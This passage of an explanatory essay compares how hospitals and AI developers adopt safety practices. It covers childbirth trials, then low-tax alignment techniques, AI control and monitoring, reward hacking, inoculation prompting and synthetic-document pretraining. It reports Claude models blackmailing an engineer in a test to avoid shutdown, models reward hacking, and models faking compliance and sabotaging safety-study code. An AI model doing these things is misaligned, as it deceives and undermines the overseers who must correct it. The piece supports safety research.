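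*Does adherence to evidence-based practices during childbirth prevent perinatal mortality?* (Semrau, Miller and colleagues, 2020) found that, across 3,274 observed births, each additional practice was associated with 22% lower odds that a live-born baby would die in the first week. If that link were causal, the average of 3.2 extra practices in coached facilities should have cut those deaths by more than half (0.78 to the power of 3.2 is 0.45), but the trial found no reduction. A better explanation is that well-run facilities, or healthier mothers and babies, have both more completed practices and fewer deaths. In some cases the baby's condition causes the missed practice, since staff generally don't weigh a baby who is dying. Barnhart and colleagues found that facilities with more frequent coaching visits performed more practices but had no better health outcomes.

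Staff in BetterBirth also had limited time and attention. The 30 observed facilities averaged five or six deliveries a day, with only one or two birth attendants on each shift. Time spent on a practice that nobody followed up was unavailable for other work. Nobody measured what staff gave up to make room for the checklist, so the third premise is plausible here but untested.

### The effect when staff used the checklist

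In *The World Health Organization Safe Childbirth Checklist on Essential Birth Practices* (February 2026), Kaplan, Delaney and colleagues pooled the BetterBirth trial in India with two smaller randomized trials in Indonesia and Pakistan to find out whether the checklist works when staff use it. Observers saw staff use it in 60% of births in India, 54% in Pakistan and 36% in Indonesia.

Simply comparing births with and without the checklist would be misleading, because careful staff are more likely to use it and probably provide better care anyway. Kaplan and colleagues instead estimated what is called the complier average causal effect. The basic idea is to take the difference between the randomly assigned groups and divide it by how much the programme increased use of the checklist:

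effect where staff complied = difference in outcome ÷ difference in checklist use.

Facilities assigned to the checklist performed 3.6 more of 15 practices per birth than the others. If the programme raised checklist use by 60 percentage points, the effect where staff used it was 3.6 ÷ 0.60 = 6.0 practices, which matches the published estimate. To get that estimate, Kaplan and colleagues first predicted checklist use from the random assignment, then related outcomes to the predicted use.

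The method assumes that the programme affects births only through the checklist. That is doubtful here because coaches also dealt with managers and supplies, so the checklist's estimated effect includes any benefit from that work. The method also only rescales the difference between the groups, so it can't find a benefit where that difference is zero.

Kaplan and colleagues found no significant difference in deaths across all the births. More than nine in ten births came from BetterBirth, so the pooled result was likely to resemble BetterBirth's. But in the months when observers were present, facilities assigned the checklist had 9.8 fewer stillbirths per 1,000 births than the other facilities observed (uncertainty range 1.1 to 18.5). For births where staff complied with the checklist, the estimate was 14.5 fewer per 1,000.

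This is a reason for another trial, but it is weak evidence that the checklist saves lives. Facilities had averaged about 16 stillbirths per 1,000 births before the programmes began, so a fall of 9.8 per 1,000 would be a reduction of around 60%, which is surprisingly large. Many of the practices that improved most, such as taking the newborn's temperature, come too late to prevent a stillbirth. Even with observers present, there was no significant difference in first-week deaths, or in stillbirths and first-week deaths combined. Kaplan and colleagues argue that poor fidelity may have hidden the checklist's potential. That could be true, since staff probably try harder when someone is watching, but one could make the same argument for almost any practice that fails a trial. Another trial is under way in several African countries.

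### Why the E-MOTIVE trial succeeded

A cheap package of measures can also work very well. *Randomized Trial of Early Detection and Treatment of Postpartum Hemorrhage* (Gallos, Devall and colleagues, 2023) tested one for heavy bleeding after birth, the leading cause of maternal death worldwide. Staff had usually judged blood loss by eye, often underestimating it, and had sometimes held back stronger treatments until the first ones failed. The E-MOTIVE programme gave them a plastic drape that collects and measures the blood, and staff were to give a bundle of treatments that WHO already recommended once a woman had lost too much.

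The trial randomly assigned 80 hospitals in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Tanzania to the programme or to usual care, and covered 210,132 births. Physician's Weekly (2023) reports that staff detected 93.1% of haemorrhages in the programme hospitals and 51.1% in the others. Staff used the treatment bundle in 91.2% of cases in the programme hospitals, compared with 19.4% in the others. Severe bleeding, surgery to stop bleeding or death from bleeding occurred in 1.6% of patients in the programme hospitals and 4.3% of those in the others, a 60% lower risk after statistical adjustment.

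Like BetterBirth, E-MOTIVE promoted practices that WHO already supported. But it dealt with a single emergency and fixed the step where care had been failing. Staff could tell from the drape when to act and from the bundle what to do next. In BetterBirth, staff often took no action after a high blood pressure reading. Compliance was also higher in E-MOTIVE, which took place in secondary-level hospitals, whereas most BetterBirth facilities were smaller and offered more basic care. Because the trials differed in all these ways at once, comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

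E-MOTIVE also had an easier target, because treatment affects severe bleeding more directly than it affects death, and severe bleeding is much more common. Contemporary OB/GYN (2023) reports 17 maternal deaths in the programme group and 28 in the other, and 2 Minute Medicine notes that the trial was too small to assess deaths. Even so, the evidence for this bundle is now strong enough that a similar hospital would need a good reason to delay adopting it.

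### What waiting costs

Hindsight can make caution look better than it was. Azad and Costello seemed right after ACT, but the WHO trial later showed that suitable hospitals could have been saving lives with the same drug. Lawn and colleagues were right about the drug's potential in hospitals, but wrong that uncertainty about the stage of pregnancy favoured treatment. Surveys of reversals also count only the practices that doctors adopted too soon, and leave out those they adopted too late. *A decade of reversal* surveyed a journal that, over the decade in question, published 756 articles in which a new practice beat the existing standard and 165 in which it did not.

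Based on the WHO trial, a hospital that met the trial's conditions and had 100 eligible women a year could have prevented about four babies' deaths annually, so waiting from 2014 to 2020 would have meant about 24 more deaths. Testing the treatment also meant withholding it from the placebo group. If babies in that group had died at the same rate as those in the treatment group, about 55 more would have survived, although nobody could have been sure of that beforehand.

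The earlier formula also left out the years that hospitals often take to adopt a practice after a trial shows that it works. If waiting for the trial delays adoption by another five years, the expected number of lives lost by waiting in the invented example doubles from 35 to 70, which is more than the 45 lives at risk from adopting too early. After the WHO trial, its lead researcher told Healio's *Dexamethasone associated with lower risk for neonatal death, stillbirth* (2020) that the drug was still not that widely used, especially in low-resource countries.

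Waiting is therefore easiest to defend when someone is collecting the missing evidence. In 2018 Hodgins argued that health leaders should stop promoting steroids in poorer countries until there was robust evidence of benefit, and WHO was already running the trial that would supply it. By contrast, Victorian surgeons who doubted Lister apparently never ran the comparison that *The Lancet* kept proposing.

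### What the view predicts for AI developers

On this view, AI developers will be slow to adopt alignment techniques with thin evidence, and are right to be. Suppose a research group reports that an inexpensive change to training halves how often a small model lies. A frontier developer could reasonably hesitate because the result may not replicate, or may not carry over to a much larger model. The change might also teach the model to lie in ways the test doesn't detect, which would be worse than doing nothing because the developer would trust the model more. If this view is right, adoption should pick up soon after independent teams reproduce the result on large models, even if the developers' culture and incentives haven't changed.

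The value of waiting depends on how easily a developer can reverse a decision to adopt a technique. If it can drop a failed technique from the next model, *L* is small and there is less reason to wait. Developers also release new models often, so a two-year trial may produce evidence about models that nobody uses any more. Both points favour trying a low-tax technique early and measuring its effects, unless it could hide the problem it is meant to fix.

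Doubt is also a convenient excuse for a company that doesn't want the extra work. A developer that really doubts a technique should be willing to test it and say what result would change its mind. It should also demand equally strong evidence for techniques that make its products more attractive. If it adopts those after one promising experiment but wants years of proof for a safety technique of similar cost and risk, incentives explain the difference better than caution does.

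## How AI developers choose safety techniques: the competing accounts

People who work at or closely with AI developers have offered accounts of why companies use some safety techniques and ignore others. Several of the best-known come from Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies alignment. Nobody has tested these accounts the way economists tested the new die in Sialkot. They are informed opinion, often from people who want developers to do more, but specific enough to compare with the medical evidence.

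### Pressure and inconvenience

In October 2021 a member of the public asked Redwood Research's staff why, in an imagined 2035, too few of the richest developers were using tools Redwood had built, even though the tools made advanced AI much safer with hardly any loss of performance. Buck Shlegeris (2021), in *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA*, answered with a simple model in which developers build aligned AI if the pressure on them to use reliable alignment techniques is greater than the inconvenience of using them.

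The pressure can come from a company's leaders, employees, investors, regulators or customers. Shlegeris listed four kinds of inconvenience, any of which can remain even when the safer model performs just as well and costs no more to train:

- The technique may need different technology. Suppose a safe model required code in Haskell, a programming language less prone to bugs than Python. Haskell isn't fundamentally worse for the job, but the existing tools are in Python, so switching would take a lot of annoying work.
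- It may need a more complicated process with more moving parts.
- It may need work the company is bad at. Shlegeris had the impression that AI researchers dislike dealing with the people who label data and rate answers, and so underuse techniques that depend on them.
- It may need a capable and independent red team, meaning a group that attacks the company's own model to find its faults, and managers who take that team's concerns seriously.

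Shlegeris described three ways a developer could fail to use a good safety technique. The developer might not care, in which case there would be almost no pressure to use it. It might care somewhat but find the technique too inconvenient. Or the technique might make the model uncompetitive, in which case even strong pressure might not be enough. A low-tax technique by definition doesn't make the model uncompetitive, which rules out the third failure. Shlegeris said the first would surprise him, because he thought outsiders could persuade basically every existing developer to do fairly easy things. That leaves inconvenience as the main obstacle to low-tax techniques. He also guessed that perhaps 30% of the risk of a catastrophic AI accident came from cases where researchers had more or less solved the problem in time but developers didn't use the solution.

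The model is useful as a checklist but hard to prove wrong. If a developer ignores a technique, a supporter can always say that the pressure was too low or the inconvenience too high, unless someone measured both beforehand. The model also treats the company as a single decision-maker, so it would have wrongly predicted quick adoption of the die in Sialkot, where owners and cutters had opposite interests.

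*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) categorizes 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about improving human feedback, which also makes chatbots more helpful. None was about controlling AI models that might be working against their developers. This fits the idea that companies prefer safety work that improves the product, though 19 papers were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), where the commercial benefit is less obvious. The count covers only published research, so it doesn't show which techniques the companies used.

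### Buying safety or buying approval

In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Shlegeris later described a second model, in which a developer is willing to give up a limited amount of usefulness for safety. If it does this efficiently, it chooses the measures that reduce risk the most per unit of usefulness lost. Someone who wants more safety can then either invent techniques that sacrifice less usefulness or persuade the developer to give up more.

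Shlegeris thinks developers use their safety resources efficiently in two situations. In one, the developer shares the values and beliefs of the people worried about safety but has to hurry, perhaps because a dangerous competitor is a year behind. In the other, the developer cares less about the risk but makes concessions up to a fixed limit and lets safety-minded people choose them. Employees are well placed to negotiate these concessions because the company may not want to lose them, and because they can tell from the inside which measures are worth asking for and whether managers keep their promises.

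The model fails when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs about what makes AI safe, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The developer then has a reason to do whatever satisfies those people with the least effort. Suppose it will delay a release by two days, which is long enough to run one of two tests. The first cuts the risk of a serious accident by 20%, but few outsiders would understand it. The second cuts the risk by 2%, but produces a report that critics would like. A developer worried about accidents chooses the first test. One worried about critics chooses the second, and would still have no reason to run the first if researchers shortened it to one day.

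This corrects the 2021 model, which treated pressure from leaders, staff, regulators and customers as though it all pushed in the same direction. Medicare put pressure on hospitals by refusing to pay for catheter infections, but a hospital could satisfy the rule through its billing codes. Shlegeris thinks this kind of case is plausibly more important than the efficient kind. He therefore advises people outside the companies to consider how easy a measure is to explain and verify, as well as how much it costs. He also favours techniques that work even when the company using them doesn't much care whether they do.

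### Ten people on the inside

Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* (2025) considers a developer that occasionally talks about AI risk but doesn't take misalignment seriously. Only ten of its employees do. They can start projects freely, as people at startups often can, but they have little influence beyond making it easier for the company to leave them alone than to fire them.

Their safety measures must therefore use few resources; Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten people having 3% of the company's computing power. The measures must also be very easy for everyone else to comply with, because the company will undo anything that makes another team's work harder. They can still be complicated if the ten people handle the complexity themselves. This is one reason Shlegeris works on AI control, limiting the damage a model can do even if it is trying to cause harm. He thinks one team could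 run many control methods largely by itself.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that there are "approximately zero useful things" that don't affect anyone's workflow. He thought Shlegeris was greatly underestimating how complicated production systems are and how many constraints their developers face. A second commenter agreed, saying that in a fast-moving company a system that barely works counts as working, so anyone who wants to change it must offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it. Even getting information can mean interrupting busy colleagues. Shah thought this was normal in any fast-moving organization with more than 1,000 people, though another commenter worried that companies might also restrict information deliberately.

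Shah allowed one likely exception, monitoring the company's own use of its models after the fact. A team would read the records and look for signs of trouble, without holding up each action for a check. This would still make some work harder, but probably not much, and the company could use the same records for analysis it wants for other reasons. One reply to Shah was that Google's production systems are more complicated than most, so its experience may not apply elsewhere. Another was that the ten people would mostly be changing systems for internal use, which have fewer constraints than public products.

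They also disagreed about how much of the company's computing power the group would get. An equal split would give ten people out of 1,000 researchers 1%. The argument for 3% was that some of the group's projects would be obviously reasonable and useful for other purposes too. Shah guessed 0.3%, because safety teams need less computing power than the teams that make models more capable, and because a company that doesn't value their work won't give them a full share. Another commenter pointed out that 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised to its former "superalignment" team and then withdrawn. Shah didn't think the disagreement mattered much, since he believed a team could do useful safety work with 0.3%.

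The hospital evidence mostly supports Shah. Nearly all the precautions in the earlier sections required somebody to do something extra. Stocking only chlorhexidine came closest to an exception, but it still needed help from hospital chief executives, and Shlegeris's ten employees might not get that help from their own chief executive.

Shlegeris has since become less enthusiastic about this approach. In the later Redwood post, he still thinks it reasonably likely that a few people using low-cost techniques will be an important source of safety, but he now puts relatively more weight on pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices.

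### One team or twenty

An invented example shows why computing cost can be a poor guide to what a developer will use. Suppose two techniques reduce risk equally. Technique A uses 5% of the company's computing, and one team of ten engineers runs it full-time. Technique B uses 1%, but twenty teams of ten must change how they work, and each engineer loses two weeks a year. Assume 1% of computing costs $10 million a year and an engineer costs $1 million a year.

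| | Technique A | Technique B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | $50 million | $10 million |
| Engineers' time | 10 years, or $10 million | 400 weeks, or about $8 million |
| Total | $60 million | $18 million |
| Teams that must cooperate | 1 | 20 |

B costs less than a third as much, even counting the engineers' time, so an efficient developer would choose it. But it needs 20 teams to cooperate. If each has a 90% chance of complying, independently of the others, 18 will comply on average, but the chance that all 20 do is only 12% (0.9 to the power of 20). Compliance by 18 teams may be good enough if each team's compliance makes its own model safer, but close to useless if the aim is to stop a misbehaving model from getting out through any unprotected system.

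The ten concerned employees couldn't install either technique as it stands, because technique A needs more than 3% of the computing power and technique B disrupts everyone else. But they might be able to run a smaller version of A. If A consists of checking what the company's AI agents have done, 3% of the computing power would be enough to check 60% of the actions, and 0.3% would be enough to check 6%. With B, they would still have to persuade the other teams one by one.

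If this is right, techniques like A should often be in partial use even at companies whose leaders have little interest in them, while techniques like B should be rare unless senior managers insist on them.

### Keeping safety methods secret

A developer can't use a technique it has never heard of. Hospitals learn about new practices from journals, but much of the research on frontier models takes place inside competing companies. *On closed-door AI safety research* argues that decision-makers at these companies may have commercial reasons to keep safety methods to themselves, a practice it calls safety hoarding. A company might want customers to think of it as the only safe supplier. It might want a head start on meeting stricter laws, or prefer not to give rivals a method that also makes models more useful. It might also keep quiet about a new technique that is too expensive to use, to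 avoid criticism for not using it.

The evidence that developers withhold some safety research is fairly good but mostly anecdotal. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI did publish most of its work relevant to existential risk, while Steven Adler, who had left the company, reported resistance to publishing research that drew attention to such risks. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Anthropic researchers said they were generally free to publish but weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

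The motives are much less certain. Writing a good paper takes time, routine engineering may not seem worth publishing, and some results could help people misuse a model. The post accepts that such harmless explanations may be enough. Its best evidence for hoarding is a study of another industry by Sandhaus and colleagues, in which people at self-driving car companies described safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

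One reader objected that customers have little reason to reward a company for preventing a global catastrophe, because everyone would bear the risk whichever supplier they chose. On this argument, companies would keep to themselves the methods that make models more reliable day to day, but would have little commercial reason to protect methods aimed only at catastrophe. Another reader suggested that companies may stay silent because openness can attract criticism. When Anthropic published tests in which its model Claude resorted to blackmail, many news articles attacked Claude, although Anthropic was the company being open about the problem.

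Safety methods can also be hard to separate from trade secrets. Tan (2026) suggests that developers probably have an "internal warehouse" of alignment research that they can never publish because it would reveal too much about how they train their models. If so, the techniques that fit most easily into a company's training process may be among the hardest for competitors to learn about.

### Do only cautious developers adopt?

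Publishing a technique doesn't mean that every developer will use it. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues that voluntary safety research could even make things worse. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) The argument has four premises:

1. Developers with more capable AI also improve it faster.
2. Cautious developers progress more slowly than reckless ones.
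3. Reckless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong policy work, cautious developers adopt more of the new safety techniques.

Each new technique would then slow down the cautious developers and help the reckless ones take the lead. The post recommends spending more on lobbying for rules that apply to everyone.

Its author calls the second premise perhaps the weakest, and it is especially weak for low-tax techniques. A technique that slows a company by 1% sets it back about four days a year, which is unlikely to decide who leads. But twenty such techniques would slow the company by about 18% (0.99 to the power of 20 is 0.82), a loss of more than two months a year. A developer could reasonably accept any one of them and still worry about the total.

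Caution can also cost a company business. In early 2026, after a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense over safety, the American government designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred federal contractors from using its products. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that OpenAI then announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. But the dispute was about limits on how customers could use the models, and such limits are much more expensive than running an extra test.

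Hospitals provide evidence that competition can help. In a 2015 paper, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied how competition affects the quality of management in English public hospitals. Governments avoid closing hospitals where they expect a tight election, so some areas have more hospitals for political reasons. The study used this difference because simply comparing areas with many and few hospitals would be misleading, since badly run hospitals might attract competitors or be more likely to close. It estimated that one additional rival raised a hospital's management quality by 0.4 standard deviations. Survival after emergency heart attacks also improved.

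The English government fixed the price of treatments, so hospitals had to attract patients through quality. AI developers compete not only on quality but also on price and how soon they release new abilities. Competition should encourage safety measures whose benefits customers can see, such as protection against data leaks. It gives a developer much less reason to pay for measures against a rare disaster that would mostly harm other people. The hospital study measured management in general, so it doesn't show that competition speeds the adoption of any particular safety practice.

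### Does antitrust law stop developers from cooperating?

Developers who fear falling behind could agree to adopt safety measures together, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Courts judge most of these agreements by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, a test called the rule of reason, but they treat agreements to limit output as illegal without considering the justification.

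Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause in AI development might count as an agreement to limit output under antitrust law. A company that pauses on its own runs little legal risk, because it has agreed to nothing. But the commitments, checks and penalties that would make a joint pause work would also help prove that an agreement existed. Companies might not be able to defend the pause on safety grounds. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an association of engineers, which claimed that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public.

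The issue became a public dispute in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for an industry-wide slowdown and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some safety conversations (ABC News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one. On 18 September four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the complaint uses Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. If a court accepts that reasoning, even asking for permission to cooperate will carry legal risk.

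An antitrust exemption has some support in Congress. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in draft defence legislation earlier in the year, but according to the complaint, Congress has enacted none. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that in his personal view "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought such rules could protect the leading companies from new competitors. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted the agencies to publish guidance. One pointed out that industries have long used safety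 to justify standards that suppress competition.

Some evidence also suggests that the law leaves room for cooperation. Stan reports that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks when Altman's comments appeared. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can do more joint safety work under existing law than the debate about a waiver suggests.

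Antitrust law therefore does little to explain why a developer would neglect a low-tax technique. A developer can adopt one without consulting its rivals and publish the method without their agreement. The law matters more for expensive measures that each company will accept only if the others do. It could also hinder companies from privately sharing methods that are too commercially sensitive to publish. American agencies signalled in early 2026 that they were still concerned about competitors sharing sensitive information, though they also opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

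### Where hospitals and AI developers differ

Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so researchers can't randomly assign enough of them to make a convincing comparison, whereas hospital studies have hundreds of units to compare. If three companies adopt a technique in the same year, it is hard to tell whether they copied each other or responded to the same event. Comparing teams within a company may be more informative than comparing companies, if the company allows it. But advocates also have far fewer people to persuade. A few chief executives could bring a technique into use across most of the industry, while a doctor who convinces one hospital has thousands more to convince.

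AI methods change much faster than hospital procedures. The precautions for inserting a catheter can stay the same for years, so staff learn them once and the work becomes routine. An alignment technique may need new code and new tests for each generation of models, so a company has to repeat much of the work of fitting it into its workflow. The company can also lose a technique without anyone deciding to drop it, because nobody rebuilt it for the new system. But frequent releases also give developers more chances to add a technique than a hospital with settled habits would have.

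AI developers can count failed tests and some incidents, but they cannot measure whether an alignment technique reduces the worst outcomes it is meant to prevent, because those outcomes have not happened. Hospitals, by contrast, can count infections and deaths, even if they sometimes do so badly. The lack of a similar measure in AI makes it harder to tell whether a developer sincerely doubts a technique or just finds it convenient to doubt it. A company can also more easily satisfy its critics with measures that only look good.

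Much of AI developers' work happens in software that can record whether a check ran. They could therefore measure compliance more easily than hospitals, which may need a nurse to watch every procedure.

Doctors and nurses also belong to licensed professions with standards that don't depend on their employer, such as the American rules on anaesthesia monitoring. AI engineers need no licence, and no professional body can discipline them for skipping a safety test. Those who object to a company's practices can argue, try to persuade colleagues or leave. Leaving may draw public attention to the problem. But one reply to *Ten people on the inside* warned that a company with few safety staff can then lose the people most likely to install even low-cost measures.

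## Is a low alignment tax enough? The record of five techniques

If a low alignment tax were enough, every frontier developer would use every effective technique with a low tax. Five techniques have public records detailed enough to test this, though the records are uneven. Companies publish only part of their safety work, so if a company hasn't mentioned a technique, we don't know whether it uses it. The sample is also biased towards successes, because developers usually leave no public record of methods they tried briefly and dropped.

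### Training on human preferences

To train a chatbot on human preferences, the developer first trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people will choose. If it gives answer A a score of *a* and answer B a score of *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)),

so equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of two points for A means about 88%. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to make the chatbot produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

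In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tuned versions of GPT-3 using sample answers and comparisons from about 40 contractors. Tuning the largest version took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a small tuned model to those of the untuned GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Scores on some standard tests fell, which the paper called an alignment tax, but mixing ordinary text back into the training recovered much of the loss.

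OpenAI made the tuned models its default for paying customers in January 2022 and released ChatGPT, which it trained in a similar way, that November. By the end of 2023, Anthropic, Google and Meta had described using the method. It spread much faster than hospital practices usually do.

The technique was inexpensive, but it took considerable work. Companies had to recruit raters, write their instructions, check their work and repeat much of this for the next model. In 2021 Shlegeris thought AI researchers disliked this kind of work enough to neglect techniques that depended on it. Companies did it anyway once the result was a product that people would pay for. Both the features view and the incentive view predict this, but it is poor evidence about what developers do when most of the benefit goes to somebody else.

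The training was widely adopted, but it didn't cover everything a model does. Models in Anthropic's Claude 4 family, released in 2025, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced this largely to gaps in the safety training, which consisted mostly of preference data from ordinary chat. That training was sufficient while people mostly chatted with the models, but Anthropic kept relying on it after the models began acting on their own with software tools, and it was no longer enough.

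### Inoculation prompting

During reinforcement learning, a model sometimes reward hacks, meaning it earns a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a coding model might write a function that just returns the one answer the test checks for. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that the obvious remedy, detecting the cheating and penalizing it, can teach the model to cheat in ways the detector misses.

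In inoculation prompting, the developer leaves the flawed training examples in place and adds an instruction that openly asks for the bad behaviour. The developer then removes the instruction when the model is put into use, hoping that the model won't show the behaviour without it.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four settings. In one, a small model learned from coding solutions that were all written to cheat by passing a single visible test. Some of the training prompts asked for code that would work only on that test and fail on all other inputs. Models trained with such instructions cheated less and wrote more correct programs than a model trained without them. With two of the four instructions, the model became better at coding than it was before training.

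The other settings were restaurant reviews with a misleading pattern in the ratings, maths problems in which the user's proposed answer was always right, and persuasive but abusive replies on a discussion forum. Most of the instructions helped in these settings too. Unrelated instructions such as "Answer in English" did much worse, so the benefit doesn't come simply from changing the prompt between training and use.

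Wichers and colleagues think the technique works because a model that already cheats on request has little to learn from an example of requested cheating, so training does less to change its ordinary behaviour. Their results support this explanation. Instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally gave better protection, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases they tested. Developers can therefore choose an instruction with little effort by trying several on the model before training it.

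The alignment tax is about as low as it could be, since the technique only adds an instruction to each training prompt and causes little loss of skill. But the developer has to know in advance which behaviour to name, and some of the trained models became more willing to follow harmful requests. Small changes in wording can also affect the results. In the maths setting, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

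Anthropic then tried the method in conditions closer to real training. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes how researchers gave a model hints about cheating and then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, but also began to fake compliance with safety rules and tried to sabotage code for the safety study itself. Strict warnings against cheating made this wider misbehaviour worse, while permission to cheat reduced it by 75% to 90%, according to Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, who ran the experiment.

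According to The Decoder, Anthropic says it already uses the technique in real Claude training as a backstop against undetected cheating. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) adds that the company's risk reports describe using it to train two later models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Neither source gives the share of training runs that use the technique.

Later research gives other developers some reason to hesitate. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that inoculated models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the training instruction, even if the prompt meant the opposite. The problem shrank but did not disappear when the training examples came from the model itself or included its reasoning, which is closer to what Anthropic does. Africa and Holmes gave the original instruction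 to models trained with a refined version of the technique. In their main usable comparisons, 12% to 32% of the answers were misaligned.

It is also unclear how much of the measured benefit comes from inoculation. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* reports that training with any fixed prompt can tie what the model learns to that prompt, so both good and bad habits fade without it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), which promotes a rival method, inoculation reduced cheating under reinforcement learning only partially and inconsistently. Cheating rates ranged from 23% to 45% depending on the prompt at test time, compared with about 50% for an unprotected model given its usual training prompt.

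Researchers have proposed repairs, but these take more work than the original one-line change. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* objects to using the same instruction on every example and recommends mixing in clean examples without it. That version let through less of the bad behaviour in all 36 comparisons the paper reports. Africa and Holmes replaced the instruction with an invented word that users cannot type. The developer has to teach the model the word first and remove it before release, and the method still failed on flattery and harassment. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, introduced such a word at an earlier stage of training and did no better than with the plain instruction.

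It is unknown whether OpenAI, Google or any other frontier developer uses inoculation prompting. One of O'Brien's co-authors works at OpenAI, so somebody there evidently knows about the technique, but awareness is only an early step towards adoption. Results from finished models are also weak evidence. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from both OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, but many different changes in training could have produced that.

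### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

A language model begins by learning to predict text, and some of that text is about AI systems that lie, scheme or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects how models behave. They trained several small models from scratch, and for one of them, about 1% of the text consisted of synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and chooses well. They gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. The added documents cut the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%.

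The rate of bad choices also fell, from 40% to 6%, on 1,503 questions for which nobody had written any documents. This suggests that the training did more than prepare the model for the scenarios behind the earlier figures, each of which had thousands of matching documents in the training text. The difference remained after the researchers gave both models the same further training to turn them into chatbots. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained on the added documents chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

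The documents reduced average scores on seven standard tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. Tice and colleagues consider this a minimal tax, but a company competing for the top score might not. Some of the loss could also be noise, because the researchers trained each version only once. Adding the documents late in training worked almost as well as using them throughout. When 500 million tokens (word fragments) of them were added in a short extra stage, the chatbot chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they were used throughout training. A developer can therefore try the technique on a model it already has.

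Tice and colleagues expect developers to use a safety technique more readily when its alignment tax is low, and they count both lost performance and implementation complexity as part of that tax. Their own technique does well by this standard because it needs no new algorithm and no filtering of the existing text. The claim that low-tax techniques spread is more plausible when complexity is included, because the tax then covers much of the work of fitting a technique into a workflow. It is also harder to test, because there is no agreed way to measure complexity.

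Anthropic was already doing something similar. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how its models should behave, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. In their experiments, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The improvement in alignment lasted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic has applied the methods in their post to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Tice and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to write their test questions, so Anthropic had adopted its methods before their paper was finished and did not need the paper to persuade it.

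Anthropic did have evidence of a failure in its own product. Claude 4 was the first family of models it assessed for alignment during training, and the assessment revealed blackmail among other problems. The case resembles that of the English intensive care unit, which changed its habits after an unexpectedly high infection rate.

The company first tried a more direct fix. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the blackmail test, and the blackmail rate fell almost to zero. A company that cared only about its published score could have stopped there, but the model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5.

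*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training on synthetic documents does not protect a model against the wider misalignment that reward hacking can cause, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods reduce reward hacking. Hu, Wright and colleagues found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that documents that merely discussed a model's tendency to cheat could either increase or decrease its cheating, so the content of the documents needs care.

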